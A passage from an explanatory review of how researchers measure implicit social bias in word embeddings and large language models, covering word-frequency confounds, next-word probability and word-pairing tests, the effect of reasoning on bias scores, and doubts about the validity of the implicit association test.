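Van Loon and colleagues found a case in which frequency did lead to a false conclusion. They wanted to know whether anti-Black bias in local Twitter posts matched the racial attitudes of the people living there. They collected 1.12 billion tweets, excluding retweets, from 214 US metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2014.

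Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets from all the areas together, then continued training it separately for each area on 500,000 of that area's tweets. They ran the WEAT for Black and White names on each area's vectors, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 paper. They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the scores.

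They compared these scores with five other measures. Two came from Project Implicit: the average result on the race IAT, and how much more warmly people said they felt towards White Americans than towards Black Americans. Two came from surveys of White residents, which measured racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. The fifth was residential segregation.

The table gives the strength of each association in standard deviations. Without controls, the figures are ordinary correlations. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

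| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Share of Black residents | Frequency of Black names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race IAT | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Warmth towards White people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| White residents' racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| White residents' opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

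All the associations in the first two columns are statistically significant, but three of the five measures have the opposite sign from the one expected. Areas with more anti-Black bias in their tweets had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. A researcher who had looked only at the IAT could have reported that local language predicts local implicit bias, even with many controls.

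The frequency of names can explain both the expected and the unexpected signs. Where few Black Americans live, Twitter users mention Black names less often, the names' vectors move closer to those of negative words, and the WEAT shows more bias. The IAT averages include everyone who took the test in an area. Black participants probably show less preference for White people, so areas with more Black residents would have lower averages. The surveys of resentment and affirmative action, by contrast, include only White residents, and the negative signs suggest that their opposition was stronger where more Black Americans lived.

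Once Van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among all the names in the test, none of the five associations was significant. The association with the IAT fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They conclude that the WEAT was merely a noisy measure of how rare Black names were.

The evidence is strong but leaves some doubt. With 214 areas, the 95% interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.07 to 0.19 at its narrowest, so a modest real association remains possible. The figure for segregation did not shrink compared with the other controls, and lost significance only because the estimate became less precise. Controlling for name frequency could also remove some real information, if people in more prejudiced areas mention Black people less. A more direct test would resample each area's tweets until the names were equally common everywhere, then rerun the WEAT.

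### What can researchers do about it?

Longer word lists reduce the influence of any single word. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) repeated several of the 2017 tests on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, using much longer attribute lists from an established dictionary for text analysis. European American names were still closer to positive words than African American names were, mathematics and science were closer to male words than the arts were, and male names were closer to work and female names to family.

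When Sutton and colleagues also replaced the eight male and eight female names with a much longer list of baby names, only minor differences between male and female names remained in the career result. The original names may have been unusually stereotyped. But a long list of baby names also includes many rare ones, and random error in their vectors pulls cosines towards zero, which would hide a real difference. Repeating the test with only the common names on the list would help separate the two explanations.

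Another remedy is bootstrapping, which draws random samples of words from the lists, recalculates the score for each sample and measures how much the scores vary. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) does this for each year to put 95% intervals around its gender scores for home, work and politics. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) varies both the words and the length of its lists over 1,000 rounds of sampling and finds little variation.

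Bootstrapping shows whether a few words drive the result, but it draws every sample from the original list. If all the names for one group are rare, they will be rare in every sample, and the interval will be narrow around a distorted score. A list that measures the wrong concept causes the same problem. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) therefore also compares its scores with human annotations. Its list for a good physical state includes *happiness* and *confidence* alongside *energy*, so the scores might partly reflect mood, which only an outside comparison can reveal.

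The most direct way to reduce the effect of word frequency is to match it across the attribute lists. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest choosing lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training until the two lists are balanced. They concede that it is difficult to balance every word in a long list at once. Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for frequency in the analysis or using embeddings designed to ignore it. Their results show why ordinary social and economic controls are not enough.

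An association that appears in several embeddings is less likely to be an accident of training or text. Nine of the ten associations in the 2017 paper, for example, appeared in both GloVe and word2vec. Agreement between embeddings is much weaker evidence against the frequency effect, because embeddings made with different methods and settings share that effect. Agreement between an embedding and a PMI measure is stronger evidence against it, since PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled text.

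### Which findings are most exposed?

The preferences for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons are among the most reliable results. They appeared in GloVe, word2vec and direct PMI counts, and in most languages tested with lists written by native speakers. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño also found that, across all those lists, the effects did not depend on how much more common the pleasant words were than the unpleasant ones. The size of the effects is less certain because it varied widely from list to list.

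The correlations of up to 0.88 between embedding scores and human ratings of pleasantness are also unlikely to be mainly an effect of word frequency. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so frequency may contribute a little. But frequency could produce such a high correlation by itself only if it followed pleasantness almost as closely as the scores do, and many unpleasant words, such as *war* and *death*, are common.

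The gender associations of occupation words reliably correlate with the share of women in those jobs, but the strength of the correlation varies between studies. Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.90 in the 2017 paper. In their preprint, Garg and colleagues found only about 0.29, using vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text much like Sutton and colleagues' vectors. Word frequency could add to the correlation if the names of jobs held mostly by men, such as *engineer*, are also more common than the names of jobs held mostly by women, such as *hygienist*. These problems cast little doubt on the scores for *nurse* and *carpenter*, but they make the scores for jobs with a fairly even gender balance hard to trust.

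Tests that use names are more sensitive to these factors. The career test had the largest effect of the eight IAT topics in GloVe, but the effect nearly vanished with a longer list of names. The age test, which uses a few rare names, failed in word2vec. For race, Apsel and Jones found an association in the same direction using PMI counts, so word frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still account for part of the effect size, which fell from 1.41 in GloVe to 0.58 in word2vec.

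Comparisons between places or periods are riskier still, because word frequency can vary along with attitudes. Lewis and Lupyan's comparison of languages would be affected if the relative frequency of male and female words varied across languages with people's stereotypes. In historical studies, writers may mention a group more often as its social position improves, and its scores could then become more positive without any change in how writers describe it.

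The finding most open to doubt comes from *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, in which Caliskan and colleagues reported in 2022 that the most common words in English embeddings tend to be closer to words for men than to words for women. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues found the same pattern in shuffled text, where no word had any real association with either gender.

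## Do large language models show the same associations?

The WEAT requires one fixed vector for each word, which static embeddings such as GloVe provide. A large language model also starts with one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), but a series of processing steps called layers then updates the vectors using the surrounding text. *Rose* starts with the same vector in "a bright red rose" and "the sun rose", but after a few layers it has a different vector in each. To run the WEAT on these updated vectors, a researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer, and a way to combine the vectors of words that the model splits into several tokens.

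Outside researchers can't make these choices for many of the strongest models, because the companies that own the models provide only the output. Developers also train most models further after the initial training on text, partly to keep stereotypes out of their answers. An association may therefore exist in a model's internal vectors without appearing in what it writes. Researchers have looked for associations in the vectors, in the probabilities that models assign to possible next words, and in the models' answers.

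### Sentence templates and sampled sentences

The first adaptations put each test word in a sentence. In 2019, May and colleagues used simple template sentences such as "This is a rose" and compared the sentence vectors. In 2021, Guo and Caliskan used real sentences instead. They repeatedly drew random sentences for each word, calculated an effect size each time and combined the results.

Results from this period were mixed. *RPAM* reports a previous best F1 score of 0.82 for detecting the ten associations from the 2017 WEAT paper in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If all ten count as present, the earlier method found seven. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño also found near-zero effects in language models during this period. A failure to detect an association is hard to interpret, because the association may be absent or the researcher may have picked an unsuitable sentence or layer.

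### Next-word probabilities

The Relative Probability Association Metric, which Hodel, West and Caliskan introduced in *RPAM*, avoids choosing a layer by using the model's own predictions. The researcher inserts a target word into a short prompt, such as "These words are associated: rose and", and reads off the score the model gives to each attribute word as the next word. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the attribute words alone:

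p(v, t) = exp( z(v, t) ) / sum of exp( z(u, t) ) over all attribute words u

Here z(v, t) is the model's score for attribute word v after target word t. The example below uses invented scores for *rose* with two pleasant and two unpleasant words.

| Next word | Score z | exp(z) | Probability p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| love | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| peace | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| death | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
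| filth | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The pleasant words average 0.44 and the unpleasant words 0.06, so *rose* scores 0.38. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the WEAT, with these scores in place of the differences in cosine. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a target's score depends only on the pleasant words' combined share, here 88%. A few common words such as *love* can make up most of that share, so a list of 25 attribute words may work like a much shorter one.

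Restricting the probabilities to the attribute words removes differences in how likely any of them is to come next. On GPT-2, the metric's scores for 399 words correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.79 with this step and −0.37 without it.

The metric gave the expected direction for all ten WEAT associations in GPT-2 and in two Mistral models, one of them trained further to follow instructions. Its rank correlations with the pleasantness ratings were about 0.7 in all three. Static vectors had reached ordinary correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with the same ratings, so the newer models do not match the ratings more closely on this measure.

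The perfect result on GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers developed their prompts on it. They started from a prompt about antonyms, tried variations, and checked each against human ratings and the effect sizes for the WEAT word lists. The Mistral models are a fairer test because the researchers did not tune the prompts on them. But those models date from 2023, and the method doesn't work on models whose developers withhold the probabilities.

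The instruction-trained Mistral model also rated the 399 words directly, on a scale from one to five. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, while its next-word probabilities correlated with them at 0.70, so how closely the model matched people depended on the measure.

### Do models share the dimensions of human ratings?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. Ratings on different scales correlate so strongly that three dimensions capture most of the differences: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looks for the same dimensions in language models' stored token vectors, which can be treated much like a static embedding.

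The researchers used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words on many scales, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They turned each of 28 scales into a direction, like the rich–poor line in *The Geometry of Culture* but averaged over ten pairs of opposites such as *kind* and *cruel*. They then calculated the cosine between each direction and each of 301 words. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlation between these cosines and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

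The researchers also compared how the scales relate to one another. If people tend to rate soft things as kind, the model's soft–hard and kind–cruel directions should be similar. In the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlation between the same two scales, across all 378 pairs of the 28 scales. This correlation is better evidence of shared organisation than a set of matching WEAT scores.

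Principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions that account for most of the variation, partly reproduced the survey's dimensions. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the models, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first was good–bad, as in the survey, and the third roughly matched activity. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with *plain* and *slow* at one end and *spicy* and *fiery* at the other.

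Kozlowski and colleagues then altered the vectors to see how the answers would change. When they moved *winter* towards *beautiful*, for example, the model also became more likely to describe winter as kind. In general, the closer two directions were, the more a shift along one affected answers about the other. In the smallest model, the effect reached about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs.

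Part of this follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a step of length 1 along the first also moves 0.3 along the second. The experiment also shows that the model's answers depend on these directions. It doesn't show how the model would respond to new information about winter, or whether related words such as *snow* would change too.

In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) examined the intermediate layers instead of the stored vectors. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models four prompts, including a request for a definition, about each of 360 words and averaged the resulting vectors. In the Llama models, the correlations with human ratings on 32 scales ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

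Again, only the good–bad component clearly matched on its own. The second and third differed from those in the survey, although the three components together spanned a similar space. Kozlowski and Boutyline found this similarity by looking for the best-fitting rotation, a method that would produce some agreement even between unrelated patterns. The good–bad dimension is therefore the best-supported shared dimension, as it was for static vectors and the IAT.

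The 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the ratings no better than the 3-billion-parameter one, and slightly worse on average. Studies of models' answers, however, suggest that size does help. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions by 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The larger models' ratings had a structure more like people's, although the improvement differed between dimensions. Size accounted for 16% of the variation in similarity across 100 comparisons between a model and a person. Because these comparisons involved only five models, the estimate could easily reflect something else that changed as models grew.

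### Asking a model to pair words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published a test that needs only a model's answers. They had described it a year earlier in a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The prompt gives the model two names, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and a shuffled list of words such as *wedding* and *office*. The model has to write one of the two names after each word. The preprint defines the score as

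score = family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia + career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word, 0 means it showed no preference, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 paired *boy* with five of the seven sciences and *girl* with five of the seven humanities, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

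The preprint's worked example divides by the number of words in each category, while the formula divides by the number given to each name. If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the formula gives 0.35 and the example's method gives 0.29. Later studies would need to use the same version for their scores to be strictly comparable.

In the preprint, Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found associations in the expected direction for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on direct tests. In one of these tests, it correctly answered 98% of ambiguous questions by saying there was not enough information.

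The scores reflect how consistently the model follows an association more than how strong the association is. The model has to choose one of the two names, with no option for "neither". If *Ben* were only slightly more likely than *Julia* for every career word, and *Julia* only slightly more likely for every family word, a model that always wrote the more likely name would score 1. WEAT's effect size has a similar weakness.

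Ambiguous words complicate these results too. GPT-4 paired *white* with all eight pleasant words on a list and *black* with all eight unpleasant ones. The prompt did not mention people, and *black* has many negative uses in English, such as *black mood*. Across the models, the association was weaker but still present when the test used African names instead.

Larger models tend to score higher. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which applies the test to medical topics, reports an average of 0.38, with 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models may have stronger stereotypes, but they may also be better at spotting the two categories in the list and sorting by them, which would raise the score even if the underlying association were no stronger.

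Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated with a vector-based measure of association at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by category. The vectors came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, because GPT-4's own are not public. The result therefore shows that two models trained on text have similar associations, but not that GPT-4's answers match its internal vectors. The researchers also warn against comparing their scores directly with IAT results, since the IAT measures response times and their test records choices.

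### What changes when a model reasons first?

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-pairing test with and without these steps. They used the 15 stereotypes that, by their count, had shown consistent bias in the published study, and repeated each test 50 times.

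| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Scores fell by more than two thirds in the GPT and Claude models but barely changed in the other two. The Claude result is easier to interpret than the GPT one, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off within the same model. For GPT they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

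Claude Opus 4.1 has the same stored parameters whether reasoning is on or off, so the lower score can't mean that the association has disappeared from the model. Reasoning changed how the model used what it had learned, and a test of answers can't separate what a model has learned from how it uses it.

The drop was largest for the stereotype linking Black people with guilt and smallest for skin tone, where the words *dark* and *light* have many meanings unrelated to people. This suggests reasoning helps most when the model can easily recognise that a question involves a stereotype.

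To find out whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones also tested words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, *restore* often occurs near words like *peace*, and *cause* near words like *damage*. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, found that such words still bring positive or negative associations to mind. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like *restore* with pleasant words and words like *cause* with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change the scores in any model.

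In the GPT and Claude models, these scores rose slightly with reasoning, whereas they should have fallen too if reasoning generally overrode patterns learned from text. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets models apply values from their later training, which covers race and gender but not the words that *restore* usually appears with. The evidence for this is indirect. The second experiment used only eight neutral words, and their associations were weaker to begin with, about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, so they had less room to fall.

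Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside models to explain why indirect tests reveal stereotypes that direct questions do not. They found that models trained to avoid bias often fail to represent race internally when a word such as *black* is ambiguous. Nothing would then trigger what the model has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. Reasoning might lower the score by making the racial meaning explicit. This would fit the large drop for guilt and the small one for skin tone, but neither study tested it directly.

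### Networks of free associations

The word-pairing test limits a model to two options. In a free association task, people see a cue word and give the first words that come to mind. For *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku nearly 12,000 cue words from an existing study of people. As in the human study, they collected three responses to each cue and repeated this 100 times.

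Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, turned the human and model responses into four networks. Each word is a node, and the more often one word was given in response to another, the stronger the link between them. To measure how closely a group is associated with a trait, they put "activation" on one word and let it spread through the network. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to the words it is linked to, in proportion to the strength of each link.

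Suppose *hospital* starts with 100 units of activation and has links of strength 30 to *doctor* and 20 to *bed*. After one step, *hospital* has 50 units, *doctor* 30 and *bed* 20. The process continues until activation has had time to cross the whole network. Earlier research found that the final amounts correlate with how quickly people recognise a word after seeing a related one.

All four networks showed the same pattern for gender. Activation spread more strongly to adjectives like *compassionate* from words such as *woman* and *feminine* than from their male counterparts, and more strongly to adjectives like *forceful* from the male words. The effect was strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's.

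The human and model networks agreed less about which groups have pleasant associations. *Muslim* had negative associations and *Buddhist* positive ones in the human network, while all three models' associations were more positive for *Muslim* and less positive for *Buddhist*. *African* had relatively negative associations in all four networks. People's associations with sexual orientation differed almost not at all in pleasantness between groups, but all three models' associations differed. For the two main American political parties, Llama 3 differed from people in the opposite direction on all eight emotions tested.

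Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have corrected some biases so strongly that they reversed them. A reversal that appears in all three models is probably not noise. Differences in strength are less reliable because the networks differ so much in size. Haiku's network has about 65,000 links, compared with 317,000 in the human network and 547,000 in Llama 3's, so activation has fewer routes to follow. The political test also uses only two starting words, and the researchers scaled its results differently from those of the other tests because they found this suited it better.

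The researchers treat free associations as a way to study a model's internal representations. But the networks are built entirely from the models' answers, and later training can change the answers to *Muslim* or *Republican* just as it can change any others. Comparing each network with the same model's vectors would show where the two differ, and the necessary data are available for open models such as Llama 3.

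### Giving the model's test to people

Bai and colleagues named their measure "LLM Implicit Bias", but psychologists usually reserve *implicit* for associations that come to mind automatically. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave people the word-pairing test to check whether it measures automatic associations. Straattaal ("street language") is an informal variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and includes words from several migrant languages, such as *doekoe* for money.

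Eighty-three people took an ordinary IAT that paired Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with and without a migration background. Their average D score was 0.99, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and migration. Seven language models then took the word-pairing test with a longer list of 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

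Another 40 people took the word-pairing test, with six words of each kind. Each took it four times, and their average score was 0.84, close to those of the highest-scoring models. In 100 of the 160 tests, they gave every Straattaal word to the person with a migration background and every standard word to the other person. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that people probably noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately sorted them, instead of responding to each word separately.

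Perfect sorting doesn't prove this, because a strong automatic association could produce the same answers. The effect of labels is better evidence. In half of the tests, the instructions named the two language varieties and the two groups of people. These labels made no difference to people's scores, as one would expect if people had already worked out the categories. They raised the models' scores by an average of 0.36. People and models can therefore get similar scores while responding differently to the same change in the instructions.

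Oldenhof and colleagues also compared each indirect test with direct ratings of how strongly Straattaal is associated with migration. IAT results and ratings correlated at only 0.19 in people, while word-pairing scores and ratings correlated at 0.58 in models, or 0.67 with labels. The researchers suggest that models may lack the human distinction between automatic and deliberate responses, so that both measures draw on the same learned associations.

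The two correlations are hard to compare, however. The human correlation is across 83 individuals, whose IAT scores are noisy, while the model correlation is across 21 less noisy averages, from seven models under three sets of instructions. Models that know little about Straattaal will also tend to score low on both tasks. For a fairer comparison, researchers could correlate the word-pairing scores and the ratings across many topics, using averages for both people and models.

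Straattaal is also an unusual topic for an association test because many of its words came from migrant communities, so someone could pair them with the expected names just from knowing the language. People might answer differently if the test paired racial groups with pleasant words, because the sorting rule would be just as easy to spot but more uncomfortable to follow.

The models in this study ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are the newest models in these comparisons, but newer ones have since replaced them. Reasoning lowered the scores of earlier GPT and Claude models on social stereotypes so much that a high score without it is a poor guide to how the same model, or its successors, would answer with reasoning on.

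## Does agreement with the implicit association test show shared concepts?

People and word vectors both link flowers with pleasantness, but this shows that the vectors contain something like a person's concept of a flower only if several assumptions hold. The IAT must measure how concepts are connected in people's minds, and the WEAT must measure how the same concepts are connected in the vectors. Those connections must be a large part of having a concept. The model must also have acquired them from people, because a match could otherwise come from something that affects both people and the model, such as stock phrases. Researchers have questioned all of these assumptions.

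### What does an IAT score reflect?

Suppose a man takes the IAT on age and sorts more slowly when old people share a key with good words. He may dislike old people. He may like them but know that his culture prizes youth. Or he may have read phrases like *old and frail* so often that *old* brings bad words to mind. Any of these would slow the same key presses, so we can't tell from his score alone which one is the cause.

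The meaning of a match between IAT scores and word embeddings depends on what the IAT measures. If the score reflects dislike, a match suggests that writers' feelings affect how they use words. If it reflects knowledge of the culture, the vectors encode the same public information that people have learned. If it reflects familiar word pairings, the IAT and the WEAT measure nearly the same thing, so we should expect them to agree.

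Reliability figures can't show what the IAT measures, because a test can measure the wrong thing consistently. Porshnev and colleagues put the IAT's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) at 0.7 to 0.9, so different parts of one sitting agree well. Between sittings, the average correlation is only 0.50. If alpha is 0.8, roughly half of the variation between people's scores lasts from one sitting to the next, 30% is consistent only within a sitting, and 20% is noise. Psychologists originally expected implicit measures to capture stable differences between people, based on associations stored in memory (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2024). Scores that change this much between sittings fit that expectation poorly.

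Comparisons with text usually average IAT scores over many people. This reduces the effect of fluctuations in individual scores, but it doesn't remove an effect that everyone shares. If a familiar phrase adds 0.15 to every participant's D score, it also adds 0.15 to the average. The IAT's validity therefore matters much more for these comparisons than its reliability does.

Many researchers who use the IAT believe it measures attitudes that arise automatically and that people can't or won't report. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) quotes two of the test's best-known advocates, Mahzarin Banaji and Anthony Greenwald, calling it a "window into the unconscious". However, *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* summarises research that found people can predict their own results quite accurately, which counts against the idea that the attitudes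 are hidden from them. Accurate predictions don't show what produces the score, since someone could predict a slow response because they know the stereotype, even if they don't share it.

If the IAT measured a separate, implicit kind of attitude, it should agree better with other indirect measures than with self-reports. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports that statistical models combining several measures gave no evidence of a separate implicit attitude. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a post on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, makes the same case and adds that the IAT agrees only weakly with other indirect measures, predicts behaviour weakly, and adds little to self-reports. The last two points are less settled than the post suggests. *On the relationship between indirect measures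 of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint project by researchers who disagree about the matter, notes that reviews of many studies give differing estimates of how well such measures predict behaviour.

Citations in this dispute are not always reliable. Porshnev and colleagues include Schimmack among their sources for the claim that the IAT has good construct validity, but Schimmack argues the opposite.

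*The Gender Violence*, a paper about an IAT on partner violence, describes a dispute over whether the IAT and self-reports should agree. If they measure the same attitude, a low correlation means that at least one of them measures it badly. If they measure different attitudes, a low correlation counts in their favor. A researcher who accepts either a high or a low correlation as support for the IAT has no way of finding out that it doesn't work. Replication Index criticizes a similar practice, letting each measure define its own construct, because it rules out disagreement between measures by definition.

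This dispute affects how to interpret one of the best results for word vectors. Across 95 topics, Bhatia and Walasek's text-based model explained 17 percentage points of the variation in IAT averages beyond what people's stated preferences explained. If the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude, the vectors seem to have captured part of it. If Schimmack is right that there is only one attitude, the extra 17 points must have another explanation. People may not have stated their preferences candidly, or the wording of the categories may affect both the IAT and the vectors.

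### Deep attitudes or familiar words?

In a 2012 comparison of word counts with 16 IATs, Lynott and colleagues concluded that the test reflects a "shallow linguistic environment" and not deep personal attitudes. They start from a theory that people understand words with two connected systems. A linguistic system tracks which words tend to occur together and gives quick, rough answers. A simulation system draws on what people have seen, felt and done, and is slower but more precise.

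To check whether an apple can be green, for example, someone could picture a green apple, or quickly answer yes because the words *apple* and *green* so often occur together. In one cited experiment, word patterns predicted people's faster responses in this kind of task but not their slower ones, while measures of the simulation system predicted the slower responses but not the faster ones. The IAT also requires fast responses, so participants may rely on word patterns there too. If *fat* and *stupid* often appear together, reading one could bring the other to mind without involving any feeling about fat people.

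They also cite a study in which participants took an IAT while holding a pen between their lips, to interfere with the facial movements that accompany emotion. The pen didn't change the scores, so they conclude that the IAT doesn't engage emotion much. That is weak evidence unless holding a pen this way reliably changes the results of tasks that do engage emotion.

The main inference also has a gap. Lynott and colleagues expected word counts to predict IAT effects if the test relied on the linguistic system, but not if it relied on deeper processing. However, people who loathe insects will probably write unpleasant things about them. Deep attitudes would produce the same correlation between text and the IAT, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

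A better test would check whether word patterns predict the fast responses within an IAT more accurately than the slow ones, as they should if responses come from a linguistic shortcut. The 4.7 million individual trials that Porshnev and colleagues analysed in their follow-up would be enough data for this.

Language seems to affect IAT results in some cases. Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019), in *Are You What You Read?*, describe a study in which Arab Israelis showed weaker pro-Arab associations when tested in Hebrew than when tested in Arabic. A settled attitude towards Arabs and Jews shouldn't depend on the language of the test. Different word patterns in Hebrew and Arabic could explain the change, although each language may also bring different people and places to mind.

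In their own study, 160 readers of two British newspapers took an IAT on immigration. The *Daily Mail* is typically hostile to immigration, and the *Guardian* is typically favourable. *Daily Mail* readers had an average D score of 0.91, where a higher score means a more negative association with immigration. But *Guardian* readers averaged 0.79, also well above the 0.65 that some researchers call strong.

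Familiar word pairings could have raised everyone's score. That would help explain why *Guardian* readers scored nearly as high as *Daily Mail* readers, when it is hard to believe that they dislike immigrants nearly as much. The immigration words included *alien*, *outsider* and *refugee*, and the negative words included *illegal*, *invasion* and *burden*. Anyone who reads English has seen the phrases "illegal alien" and "alien invasion", whatever their politics. *Native* and *citizen*, from the contrasting list, have no such connection with *invasion*.

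Word familiarity can't be the full explanation, though. Bhatia and Walasek's text-based model got the direction of some preferences wrong, such as Coke over Pepsi. People's responses on those topics must reflect something that the news text either lacked or obscured. The model also did much worse on tests that used pictures than on tests that used words. Poor search terms account for some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap if part of the agreement on word tests came from the words themselves.

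If Lynott and colleagues are even partly right, agreement between word vectors and the IAT is easier to explain and less informative. Both would reflect which words occur together in English. People's minds contain that information, so we would still learn something about people from a match, but little about what they think flowers or immigrants are like.

### What would make a WEAT score valid?

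Similar doubts apply to the vectors. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A question meant to detect depression lacks construct validity if it actually detects anxiety, even if people answer it consistently. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (Fang, Nguyen and Oberski, 2022) applies the idea to vectors for whole questions and gives examples of what counts as evidence for it.

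Convergent evidence is agreement between measures that should agree. For example, a questionnaire about stress should correlate highly with a physiological test of stress. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures that should be unrelated. Answers to two survey questions on unrelated topics shouldn't correlate just because both questions ask people to agree or disagree. If they do, the scores partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

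A questionnaire and a physiological reading can together provide good evidence of stress because they have different weaknesses. People may exaggerate on the questionnaire, and climbing stairs may raise the physiological reading, but climbing stairs doesn't make people exaggerate. The IAT and the WEAT are less independent. In Caliskan and colleagues' eight comparisons, both tests used much the same words, so a stock phrase or an ambiguous word could push both scores in the same direction. Picture tests would provide more independent evidence, but text predicts their results badly.

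Word-vector scores also correlate with human ratings of pleasantness, at up to 0.88. This is good convergent evidence that the scores capture pleasantness, but it doesn't show that they capture only pleasantness. A WEAT score for names should stay the same when the names become rarer but people's feelings about their bearers do not change. In van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets, the score seemed to follow the frequency of Black names instead. That is a failure of discriminant validity, which a high correlation with ratings of other words would not have revealed.

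In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that such problems are common in research that measures social concepts with embeddings. Researchers calculate a convenient quantity, usually a cosine, and call it "bias" or "novelty" without checking what else affects it. Their examples include the papers by Caliskan and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues. Including these two is a little harsh, since both compared their scores with employment figures, although neither ruled out every alternative explanation.

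Their argument is easiest to follow for whole documents. Suppose each document's vector has two separate parts: c for the concept of interest, such as the paper's central idea, and z for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine between documents 1 and 2 is then

cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (length of document 1's vector × length of document 2's vector)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Take two papers on the same topic with completely unrelated ideas. If the idea parts have length 1 and are at right angles, c₁·c₂ is 0. If the topic parts are identical and have length 3, z₁·z₂ is 9. Each whole vector has length √10, so the cosine is 9/10, or 0.90. A researcher who used the cosine to measure how original the second paper was would conclude that it was nearly a copy of the first.

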